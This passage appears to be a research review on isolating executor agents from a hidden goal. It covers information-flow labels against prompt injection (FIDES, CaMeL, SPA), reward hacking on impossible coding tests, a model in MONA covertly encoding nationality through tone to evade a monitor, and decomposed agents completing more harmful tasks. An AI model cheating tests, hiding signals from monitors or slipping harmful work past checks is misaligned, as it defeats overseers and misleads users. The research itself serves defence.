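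The check is ordinary code, called a reference monitor, that runs before any message is sent or any tool acts. It compares the label with what the destination is allowed to receive. The same labels always produce the same decision, so persuasive text from a model can't change it.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built their system, FIDES, for a different problem. An agent that reads emails may come across a planted instruction, such as one to forward the user's mail to a stranger, and obey it. This attack is known as prompt injection. FIDES aims to keep hostile text from steering the agent and private data from leaving through its tools. It works as follows:

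1. Each tool labels what it returns. Text from a web search is public and untrusted, for example, while text from a company database is confidential and trusted.
2. The conversation takes the strictest label of anything in it, and any tool call that the model proposes inherits that label.
3. Code checks each call before it runs. A call with real consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted conversation. A call that sends information out may go only to people who are allowed to read that information.
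4. If a tool's result would make the conversation's label stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, so the conversation keeps its label.
5. If the model needs something from inside a variable, it sends a question to a separate model that can read the content but has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable.
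6. The designer can limit that answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The label records the limit, so a policy can accept a one-bit answer from an untrusted source but refuse free text from the same source.

The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging systems. The table gives the average completion rate across the four systems without attacks, and the number of planted attacks that worked in a separate test.

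| | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 50.0% | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack but halved the ordinary agent's completion rate. Variables and the separate model recovered about 8 points of that loss. A better model recovered more. With checks on, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks using OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% using GPT-4o. Some of the remaining failures were intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

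The committee can't learn from these results how well an agent works when the hidden material is a secret, because in the tests FIDES created variables only for untrusted data and never for confidential data.

### CaMeL and SPA

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from data more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a restricted Python program. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and its permitted readers. A second model extracts information from untrusted text, and the planning model never receives the result. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tags and returns "allow" or "deny". Garby and colleagues report that turning on these policies halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

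CaMeL protects a single agent, but its guarantee doesn't hold when one agent delegates to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with three agents, each running CaMeL. An orchestrator collected job applicants' details from a database agent and pasted a summary into its instruction to a notification agent. The notification agent therefore treated a hostile line from the database as part of its user's request, and emailed the details to an outsider.

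Their remedy gives each call to a subagent two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the two channels. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The committee's system needs the same separation because a sentence in F's accounts could read like an instruction.

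*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes the component closest to an isolated executor. A planner runs once per request and writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Software checks the labels along every branch of the plan before any tool runs, and an interpreter then follows the plan exactly. One kind of step calls an isolated model with a prompt, the declared inputs and a required output format. The model has no tools and no memory of the plan.

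But this isolated model may still learn the goal. The planner writes the prompt after reading the whole request, and SPA has no rule against including the goal. The committee most needs to control what flows into the isolated model, but SPA applies no policy check there because a model without tools can't cause outside effects.

With GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. The checks rejected about 53% of plans, typically because a plan passed untrusted data to an action that required trusted data. They also reduced the attack rate from 0.4% to zero. Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks in this test, so the labels added little protection relative to the drop in completed tasks.

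### Making the goal the secret

To reverse the scheme, the committee's engineers can define two confidentiality labels. Anyone may receive items labeled "open", but only the committee, the overseer, the decomposer and the recomposer may receive those labeled "goal". The table shows how the purchase of F moves through the system.

| Item | Made from | Label | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
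| "Should we buy F?" | The committee's own words | Goal | Goes to the decomposer |
| F's accounts | F's filings | Open | Can go to any executor |
| Debts question, as the decomposer writes it | The committee's request | Goal | Blocked from the executor |
| Debts question, after the overseer releases it | The approved text | Open | Goes to the debts executor |
| Debts subanswer | The released question and the accounts | Open | Goes to the recomposer |
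| Recommendation | The request and four subanswers | Goal | Goes to the committee, blocked from executors |

The labels still protect the goal after the first round of work. If the recomposer saves its draft in a shared folder, the draft keeps its goal label and a new debts executor can't open it. The system should respond as if the file didn't exist, because the executor would learn from "recommendation_draft: access denied" that somebody is preparing a recommendation.

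Labels also give the engineers a reason to have software, not the decomposer, fill in blanks. Suppose the overseer has already released a sale-price question with a blank for the revenue executor's growth figure, which is labeled open. If software inserts the figure, the completed question is open too, but if the decomposer inserts it, the question inherits the goal label and needs a new approval.

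*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes declassification from endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. The overseer's approval of the debts question declassifies it by releasing it to the executor, and endorses it by allowing the decomposer's text to serve as the executor's instructions. The engineers can record the endorsement as an integrity label, "approved", and have the check block an executor from starting on any question without that label.

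### Why every subquestion inherits the secret

The main problem is that the decomposer has read the committee's request, so everything it writes takes the goal label, even "What debts must F repay within two years?", which reveals nothing about a purchase. Under strict inheritance, the system can't send any subquestions. The same would happen in SPA if the committee marked its request as secret, because every step of a plan inherits the request's label.

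Security researchers call the spread of strict labels "label creep". *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that the decomposer can't clear a block of this kind by reading more, since each new item leaves the label as it is or makes it stricter.

Rearranging the agents doesn't solve the problem either. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) simulated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each under different layouts. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, sending messages through a central orchestrator raised the share of calls under a strict label by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Using more agents reduced the spread of strict labels, but even the ideal layout didn't eliminate it. The committee's problem is harder because its decomposer holds the secret from the start, while secrets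 in the simulation entered only through particular tool calls.

### Ways to release a subquestion

The overseer can approve each question individually. In APPA, such an approval covers only one exact call, expires when that call runs, and leaves all labels unchanged. For the committee, this would also stop the decomposer from putting an approved question to five executors and keeping the answer it prefers. However, an overseer who reads four questions carefully may not read four hundred that way, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation cause fatigue.

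Fixed templates need less attention. If software chooses the same debts template for every request about a firm, without reading the purpose, the question inherits the open label and needs no release. If the decomposer fills in the period or the kind of debt, the question gets the goal label again. FIDES's typed labels could then record that the text is one of only 64 possible strings, and a policy could admit it for that reason. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether a value admitted in this way was harmless or a leak. That objection applies here, since even a choice among 64 strings can reveal the goal. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how well this works.

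A checking model can judge free text that a template would exclude. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built one into FlowSeal, which keeps personal assistants from revealing private records. Software intercepts every outgoing message. If the recipient isn't already trusted or banned, the software gives the protected records and the proposed text to a separate model, which answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". The assistant can't skip this step or argue with the checker. FlowSeal cut leakage from 52.2% to 0.5% in an attack that disguised a request for private facts as joint work on a shared document. Across all the simulated tests, 0–3.3% of sensitive items leaked. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative defence.

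The committee couldn't use FlowSeal's checker unchanged, because it is instructed to block anything derived from a protected record, and all four subquestions derive from the goal. The committee's checker would instead have to judge whether someone reading a subquestion could tell if the goal was a purchase or a bank loan. FlowSeal's leak rates don't measure how well a checker makes this subtler judgement.

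The last option is to loosen the inheritance rule so that an output takes labels only from the inputs it used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates which inputs were used by examining a model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each part of a text draws on earlier parts. The tool was set to miss about 1% of real flows and tested on software projects not seen in training. It removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. Only 12–14% of inputs had gone unused, so the scope for improvement was modest. In a test with an agent and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the tool removed half the unnecessary labels.

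Letting outputs inherit labels only from the inputs they used can't remove the goal label from the debts question, however accurate the tool. Xu and colleagues count an input as used if it determines a decision or a selection, and the goal determines which questions the decomposer asks. The method is more useful when an output would inherit the label by accident, as when F's accounts are translated in a conversation that also contains the chair's email. Even then, the error rate holds only if new cases resemble those used to set it, and a decomposer that has learnt to hide hints might produce cases that don't.

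For the committee's four questions, the best choice is probably a template that software selects without reading the goal, with a person individually approving anything the template can't express. A checking model could screen those exceptions first, but a "SAFE" verdict from it shouldn't replace the person's approval.

### What the proofs cover

The proofs behind these systems concern the paths data can take. For instance, the theorem of Garby and colleagues implies that results labelled open depend only on open inputs, except that a secret may still affect whether the program finishes. The theorem holds because every operation in their language updates the labels.

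A less complete system can fail through a small gap, as Garby and colleagues show for CaMeL. Adapted to the committee, their example uses two flags that both start as "yes":

- If the task is a purchase, the program sets the first flag to "no".
- If the first flag is still "yes", the program sets the second flag to "no".

The second flag therefore ends as "yes" for a purchase and "no" for a loan. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when an assignment runs. For a purchase, the program never assigns the second flag. For a loan, it assigns the second flag based on the first, which is still labelled open. In both cases, the second flag is labelled open even though it reveals the goal. SPA avoids this by labelling both branches before it runs either.

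No theorem of this kind covers the meaning of released text. If the overseer approves a leading question, the question becomes open and every later check correctly lets it through. A required output format has a similar limit. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a model restricted to a fixed list of values can still choose a false one, so a debts executor could put "none" in a field that should hold the 23-month loan.

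Text can also convey a secret through what it leaves out. In another of Shim and colleagues' attacks, someone gave an assistant a list of true and false facts about a person and asked it to delete the false ones. The assistant wrote nothing private, but the remaining entries showed which facts were true. A decomposer's choice of questions can reveal a goal in the same way, and a check that looks at one question at a time may miss it.

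The proofs also assume the initial labels are correct. If an assistant files the chair's email among F's accounts and the software labels the whole folder open, the executor can read the email without breaking any rule. The proofs do narrow the overseer's job. If the software tracks every flow, the overseer has to examine the initial labels and the released text but doesn't have to predict how each model will behave.

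### Recovering from a blocked action

When APPA blocks a call, it returns a list of permitted ways to continue, since a refusal alone would leave the task unfinished. The agent might complete a missing earlier step, get approval for that exact call, or have trusted code remove sensitive details. It can also read the risky material in a separate branch and bring back only a restricted result.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated office scenarios under two sets of instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its runs with APPA, 56.5% when the researchers removed the branches, and 35.0% when they removed the list of remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. In these scenarios, much of the drop in completed runs under strict checking came from giving the agent no way forward after a refusal. But the committee would have to change the branches, because each starts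 with a copy of the parent's conversation, like a fork in Claude Code.

The losses in FIDES and SPA came largely from integrity rules, which block actions based on outside data. A system that labels only the goal wouldn't stop the lawsuits executor from acting on a court register, so its losses might be smaller. None of these experiments tested such a system, so their losses and attack rates may not apply to it.

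Recovery also gives the decomposer more chances to get a hint through. Suppose a checking model wrongly passes 5% of goal-revealing questions, and the decomposer can keep rewording a blocked question until it passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. SPA prevents repeated attempts by running the planner once and never showing it the verdict, but this means abandoning every rejected plan. The committee could instead allow one rewording and then send the question to the overseer, along with the blocked version.

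## Choosing what executors are scored and trained on

Approved wording, separate workspaces and labels control what an executor reads, but they can't undo habits that training has put into its weights.

Hiding the final goal helps much more within a single run than in training. During a run, an executor can aim only at a score that it can see or guess, but training adjusts the executor towards a score whether or not the executor sees it.

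### Aiming at a score within one run

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a set of coding tasks that no agent can complete honestly. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software projects. A model altered the unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. A "one-off" change replaces one expected value, for example requiring 5 from a function that should return 4. A "conflicting" change keeps the check for 4 and adds a check for 5. Agents were told to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

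GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 used a wider range of tricks, including, in one case, writing an object that counted as equal to any text a test compared it with.

The researchers then varied the agents' access to the SWE-bench tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only access was a middle ground. It restored performance on the original tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected result.

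This result mainly shows that isolation took away the agents' ability to cheat. An agent can hardly pass an impossible test that it can't see, because it would have to guess which wrong value the test expects. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from code that agents had written to cope with unexpected tests. The result is only weak evidence that the agents became less inclined to cheat. The committee still benefits from their inability to cheat, but only until the score leaks, for example through a draft in a shared folder.

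Two other changes are better evidence about inclination because they left the tests in view:

- When agents could stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, replacing loose instructions with strict ones cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54%.

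Flagging worked, which is another reason to let the debts executor reply "Unknown" when the accounts don't answer its question. The recomposer also shouldn't send the executor its objections and ask it to try again. Letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised honest passes from 80% to 83%, averaged over all models, but raised cheating from 33% to 38%.

The exact rates are uncertain. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the alteration had broken the test file, for instance by stopping it from compiling. Newer models still cheat, though at widely different rates. In 600 runs on impossible coding tasks in September and October 2026, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) recorded 264 cheats, all by three of the five models. The agents clearly explained the conflict to the user in only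 27% of those 264 cases. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task, also found that current frontier models often cheat.

### How a final score trains an executor that never sees it

Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, trained a planner and a worker to answer research questions. The worker receives its role instructions, its subtask and the results of its own searches, but not the user's question. The reward, R, is 1 if the planner's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training moves the model's weights in this direction, averaged over many runs:

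R × [ Σ ∇ log π(planner's action | whole task, results so far) + Σ ∇ log π(worker's action | subtask, own search results) ]

Here π is the probability the model gives to an action, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The worker's sum contains nothing about the user's question except what the subtask reveals. But R, which depends on the whole task, multiplies both sums, so the goal still determines which of the executor's answers training reinforces, even though isolation keeps the goal out of the executor's input.

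It is possible to work out what the executor learns. Let x be everything it sees, a its answer, and T the whole task. The average reward for giving answer a is:

Q(x, a) = Σ P(T | x) × E[R | T, x, a], summed over all tasks T that could lie behind x

Training makes answers with above-average Q more likely and the others less likely. If the rest of the system stays fixed, enough training leads the executor to the answer with the highest Q, whether or not that answer is true. The executor doesn't have to know which task is real, because training averages over all the tasks behind its subquestion.

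Suppose the trainers reward a recommendation if it matches the decision they marked as right, and buying was right in 80% of the training cases. The debts executor can give an honest list of debts or reply "the debt is manageable". The recomposer gives too much weight to large loans in honest lists, so these lists lead to the rewarded decision in only 70% of cases. After "the debt is manageable", it always recommends buying, which earns the reward in 80%.

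If the executor says "manageable" with probability p, the expected reward is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.8p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which is highest at p = 1. At p = 5%, the average reward is 0.705, so "manageable" scores 0.095 above average and an honest list 0.005 below. Training therefore makes "manageable" more frequent until the executor says it every time, even though it has never read about a purchase.

A gap of ten points is large enough to learn from, since with about 150 examples of each reply it would be twice its standard error. The signal would be weaker in a long run with many executors. Zhang (2026) warns in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that one final reward becomes a noisier guide to each decision as the number of decisions grows.

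Engineers are working to remove that noise, but removing it could make the committee's problem worse. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) assigns each agent a Shapley credit, which is roughly the average difference the agent makes to the team's result. With more accurate credit of this kind, the executor would learn sooner that saying "manageable" helps, and would start saying it.

Hiding the goal does limit what the executor can learn. If purchasers and banks send it the same question and accounts, it can't learn to say "manageable" for purchases and be honest with banks. Suppose half the debts questions come from banks, for which honest lists match the rewarded decision in 75% of cases and "manageable" matches in 55%. Across all debts questions, honest lists then match in 72.5% of cases and "manageable" in 67.5%, so training favors honesty. This protection depends on having users with conflicting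 interests, so a company that uses its system only for acquisitions doesn't get it.

Training on results is also less dangerous when the final answer is a checkable fact, because true subanswers then usually score highest. Scoring a recommendation on how convincing it looks does not provide this protection. Mo and colleagues used questions with correct answers, and their trained system beat single agents by an average of 18.38% in relative terms.

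### Frozen executors and separate weights

The table compares three ways to protect executors from this pressure.

| | Does the final result still train the executor? | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the executors | No | The decomposer learns wording that exploits their habits | Executors don't improve |
| Reward the subtask alone | No, if the grader ignores the final result | Executors learn to exploit the subtask's grader | Someone has to supply or check correct subanswers |
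| Give the decomposer and executors separate weights | Yes, unless combined with another remedy | The executor still learns to say "manageable" | More models to train and run |

Freezing the executors is the simplest option because training never updates them. According to Zhang, training only the orchestrator while the other agents stay frozen takes the fewest resources and is the most common arrangement in practice. Zhang judged this from a hand-picked set of papers and systems, not a count of all systems in use. A second arrangement trains all the agents together from a shared baseline, which can be unstable. A third updates each role from its own signal and takes the most engineering.

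Developers mostly freeze executors to save money and keep training stable, so the decomposer usually still learns from final results. For example, *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats the frozen executors as part of the environment and rewards the orchestrator for correct final answers, low cost and workable plans. Zhang describes a similar reward for Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model that can direct up to 100 subagents. That reward also includes bonuses for working in parallel and for finishing subtasks, but both shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the final result. A decomposer rewarded for final results can learn to write leading questions, and frozen executors are easier to steer because they always react to a given wording in the same way.

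Frozen executors may also know the whole task. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) keep the workers fixed and let the orchestrator choose which earlier outputs each one reads, but every worker also reads the full task. Every worker in *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reads it too. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator chooses the context for each subagent and can learn from experience what to include, so training would encourage it to share the goal if that improves results. Freezing workers prevents final results from changing their weights, but a worker that has read the task can still tailor its answer to the goal during the run.

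Mo and colleagues used one model as both planner and worker, and set its role through its instructions. This needs one copy of the serving software, whereas separate models for a planner and K workers would need K + 1 copies. *Who Deserves the Reward?* also shares weights between roles.

If the planner and executor share weights, deleting the executor's sum from the training formula doesn't freeze the executor, because the planner's sum still updates those weights. A model that learns to treat loans as a minor matter when planning may do the same when executing. Separate weights prevent this spillover, but if the trainers still reward the separate executor for final results, the sums in the debts example stay the same.

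### Rewards that stop at the subtask

Rewarding the subtask alone lets executors improve without training them on the final result. The idea dates from the early 1990s, when Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, designed a hierarchy of managers in which each level sets tasks for the level below. It rests on two principles:

- **Reward hiding.** A manager rewards a sub-manager for doing the task it set, even if this doesn't serve the manager's own task. A sub-manager that fails at its task gets nothing, even if its actions happen to achieve what the manager wanted.
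- **Information hiding.** A sub-manager doesn't know what task its manager received from above. Information is hidden upwards too, because a manager's superior doesn't know how the manager chose to carry out an order.

The debts executor would therefore be rewarded for a correct list of debts, and not for answering "the debt is manageable", regardless of whether the committee then made a good purchase. The overseer would not want to copy the upward hiding, however, because it has to see how the decomposer divided the task before approving the decomposition.

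Dayan and Hinton designed the hierarchy to speed up learning, not to improve oversight. They tested it on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, repeatedly divided into quarters, down to single squares. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search within the current region. The hierarchy started more slowly than an ordinary learner because many early moves didn't carry out the managers' orders. It then learnt much faster, and the same pattern appeared after the researchers moved the target. They had barely tuned either system, so the size of the advantage means little.

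In the maze system, a manager learnt from a move only if every level below had done what it was told. Before updating the decomposer, the committee's trainers could likewise discard any run in which an executor strayed from its subquestion. Otherwise, the decomposer could get credit for a plan that worked only because an executor ignored it.

Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that hiding the higher task has drawbacks. A sub-manager that knew the higher task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. Each sub-manager also has to learn every task its manager might set, including unsuitable ones. The committee accepts the first drawback because it wants to prevent executors from bypassing the approved plan.

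Rewarding subtasks doesn't always reduce overall performance. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan and Dayan (2019) rewarded several workers for reaching goals set by a manager. The system did substantially better than methods that gave all agents a shared reward, especially as it grew, provided the manager had an adequate set of subgoals to choose from. For the committee, that condition corresponds to having a good decomposition.

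The main difficulty is judging how well the executor did the subtask. Mo and colleagues used the final result partly because they had no direct way to verify the worker's answers. Listing a firm's debts is easier to score than most subtasks, since an accountant can prepare correct lists for a few hundred firms. The trainers could then give a point for each debt with the right amount and date, and subtract one for each debt omitted or invented. Without the penalty for invented debts, the executor would learn to list every conceivable debt. A judgment of how serious a lawsuit is would be harder to score this way.

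### Limiting how far ahead training looks

The decomposer also needs a training signal, and no accountant can prepare a list of correct subquestions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose one that doesn't depend on final results. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in situation s to maximise:

reward for a now + expected rewards for all later steps

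MONA replaces the second term:

reward for a now + an overseer's approval of a

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing the consequences. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. For the committee's decomposer, the overseer would score the four subquestions before any executor answers them, and the score would not change afterwards.

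The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In two of them, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks.

In the loan task, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. This setup closely resembles a decomposer that knows a secret and an executor that sees only approved text.

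Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learnt to convey nationality through tone. For one applicant, who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the model's rewritten text described these figures favourably when the applicant was Welsh and sceptically when the researchers changed only the nationality to English. With MONA, the model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

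The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. A decomposer could similarly learn to hint at a purchase in ordinary-looking wording even if nobody had penalised it for mentioning one.

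In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but did better on thorough tests that it never saw.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in, while the MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with very inaccurate approval, they found a planning distance at which it did well without blocking the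 camera.

MONA fails if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers scored each rewritten application by passing it to a frozen copy of the model and checking the decision. The rewriting model soon learnt to convey nationality through tone again, because tone influenced the frozen copy too. Similarly, the committee's trainers would bring back the incentive to write leading questions if they ran each draft subquestion through frozen executors and scored the recommendation.

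Asking a better forecaster can have the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden signal in a rewritten application and correctly predict a high reward, which would raise the application's approval without the overseer learning why.

The method also doesn't prevent misconduct within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. A decomposer could write one subquestion that impresses the overseer but is subtly misleading. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. They also expect MONA to miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In early 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for then-current systems.

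If the company also uses approval to train executors, it has to control what the overseer knows. An overseer who knows that the chair wants the deal may give higher scores to debt lists that make the purchase look safe, and the executor would learn to write such lists. The person or model that grades the debts executor should therefore see only the subquestion, the accounts and the answer.

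## Catching harmful tasks that no single executor can recognise

A grader can check a list of debts without knowing its purpose, but whether anyone should compile the list may depend on that purpose. Suppose one client asks about F's debts in order to buy the firm, and another in order to defraud its lenders. Hiding the goal keeps the executor from serving the chair's hopes, but it also keeps the executor from recognising the fraud and refusing to help. If both requests produce the same subquestion in the same surroundings, noninterference applies to refusals too, so an executor that declines 2% of the time for the buyer also declines 2% of the time for the fraudster.

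### The same tasks under different architectures

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, measured how much this matters. They used three existing collections of harmful tasks, kept the wording and scoring fixed, and changed only how the agents were organised. None of the prompts mentioned safety, so every refusal came from the model's training. In the isolated designs, a decomposer saw the whole task and sent short instructions to specialists. Each specialist could perform only certain kinds of action and started every call in a fresh context. The table gives percentages for GPT-4o on 100 harmful and 42 harmless browser tasks.

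| | Refused at planning | Refused later | Partly carried out | Completed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75 | 1 | 14 | 10 | 92.9 |
| One executor, given a whole plan | 94 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 83.3 |
| One executor, given one action at a time | 82 | 4 | 11 | 3 | 92.9 |
| Two specialists | 40 | 2 | 20 | 38 | 95.2 |
| Four specialists | 45 | 2 | 22 | 31 | 97.6 |
| Four agents that all saw the goal | 78 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 81.0 |

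Two specialists completed almost four times as many harmful tasks as the single agent, and did at least as well on the harmless ones. A company that tested only for usefulness would have missed the increase in harmful completions. The differences among the four lowest completion rates, from 3% to 10%, could be due to chance.

The agents in the last row had no decomposer and passed work directly to one another. Their poor result on harmless tasks probably came from bad coordination, not from knowing the goal. When they also shared a full record of their work, they completed 97.6% of the harmless tasks and 8% of the harmful ones. So on these tasks, a design without isolation was as useful as four isolated specialists and about a quarter as likely to complete a harmful request.

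### Why more harmful tasks got through

The decomposer saw the whole task and still refused much less often than the single agent did. The usual explanation, that specialists can't recognise harm in a fragment, is therefore incomplete.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. The single agent let 25 tasks past planning and completed 10 of them (40%). With four specialists, 55 tasks got past planning. At the same 40% rate, the specialists would have completed 22, so the drop in planning refusals alone could account for 12 of the 21 extra completions. The specialists actually completed 56% of the tasks that reached them, but with so few tasks the difference between 40% and 56% could be chance. Blindness also had few refusals to remove during execution, since the single agent hardly ever refused once it had started. Blindness explains why nobody caught the tasks that the decomposer let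 through, but it doesn't explain why the decomposer let more of them through.

Hagag and colleagues suggest that decomposers divide tasks without assessing whether they are safe. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, found some support for this when they varied the size of the subtasks in another system. The decomposer refused 5 of 80 tasks when it handed out very small steps, and 15 when it had to describe the whole job in one instruction. But step size can't be the full explanation, because in the browser tests a decomposer that sent single actions to one executor refused 82% of harmful tasks.

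Showing executors more of the sequence did not restore refusals. When the four browser specialists could see every agent's actions and reasoning, they completed 33% of the harmful tasks instead of 31%, and refusals during execution stayed at 2%.

Ding and colleagues ran a more direct test, using tasks in which the user's request was harmless but something in the computer's environment was dangerous. They chose 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but carried out as an executor. The model did something harmful in 27.9% of them when given the original request again, and in 79.1% when given the full list of subtasks instead. When it was asked to infer the user's intention from that list, and its reconstruction was then used as the request, the rate was 86.1%. A list of steps was clearly a poor substitute for the original request, although the selection of tasks exaggerates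 the contrast.

### Other models and other kinds of task

The browser results for GPT-4o do not generalise well. This table shows the percentage of harmful tasks completed in Hagag and colleagues' study.

| | Single agent | One executor, given a whole plan | Four specialists | All agents saw the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, GPT-4o | 10 | 5 | 31 | 7 |
| Browser, Qwen3-VL | 9 | 21 | 37 | 20 |
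| Browser, Llama 70B | 27 | 29 | 35 | 36 |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Browser, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Code, GPT-4o | 9.4 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 20.6 |
| Code, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Desktop, GPT-4o | 4.5 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| Desktop, GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 15.9 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks under any design, so strong safety training can remain effective under decomposition. But completion rates don't count harmful actions in unfinished tasks. In one single-executor design, GPT-5.4 refused only 61% of the tasks at planning and took some harmful action in another 25% without finishing them.

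On code tasks, GPT-4o's executors often recognised harm. Refusals during planning fell from 84.4% with a single agent to 25.6% with four specialists, but refusals during execution rose from 2.5% to 31.9%. An executor can usually tell what code will do from the request for it, but can tell very little from a request to click a button. On both code and desktop tasks, letting every agent see the goal was no safer than using four specialists. The desktop figures are weak evidence because there were only 44 harmful tasks and GPT-4o could complete almost none of the harmless ones.

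*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) also reports mixed results with GPT-4o. Magentic-One, a framework whose executors return control after every action, completed 84% of one set of dangerous code tasks, compared with 63% for a single agent. On harmful web tasks it completed 34%, compared with 46% for the single agent. A committee therefore can't predict its own system's behaviour from the architecture alone.

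### Judging harm when the overseer approves the plan

The overseer already reads the request and the four subquestions before any executor starts, so this is the natural time to ask whether the task should go ahead. The check doesn't weaken isolation, because its result goes to the committee and not to the executors. Checking early also suits the models, since in tests by Ding and colleagues, Claude models that refused a task nearly always did so at the first step and rarely reconsidered later.

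A complete plan can reveal dangers that no single step contains. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters to judge whether a robot's plan is safe, given the whole plan and a picture of the room. It was right about 87% of the time on test sets split evenly between safe and unsafe plans. That is accurate enough for a first filter, but misjudging about one plan in eight is too many errors for a final decision.

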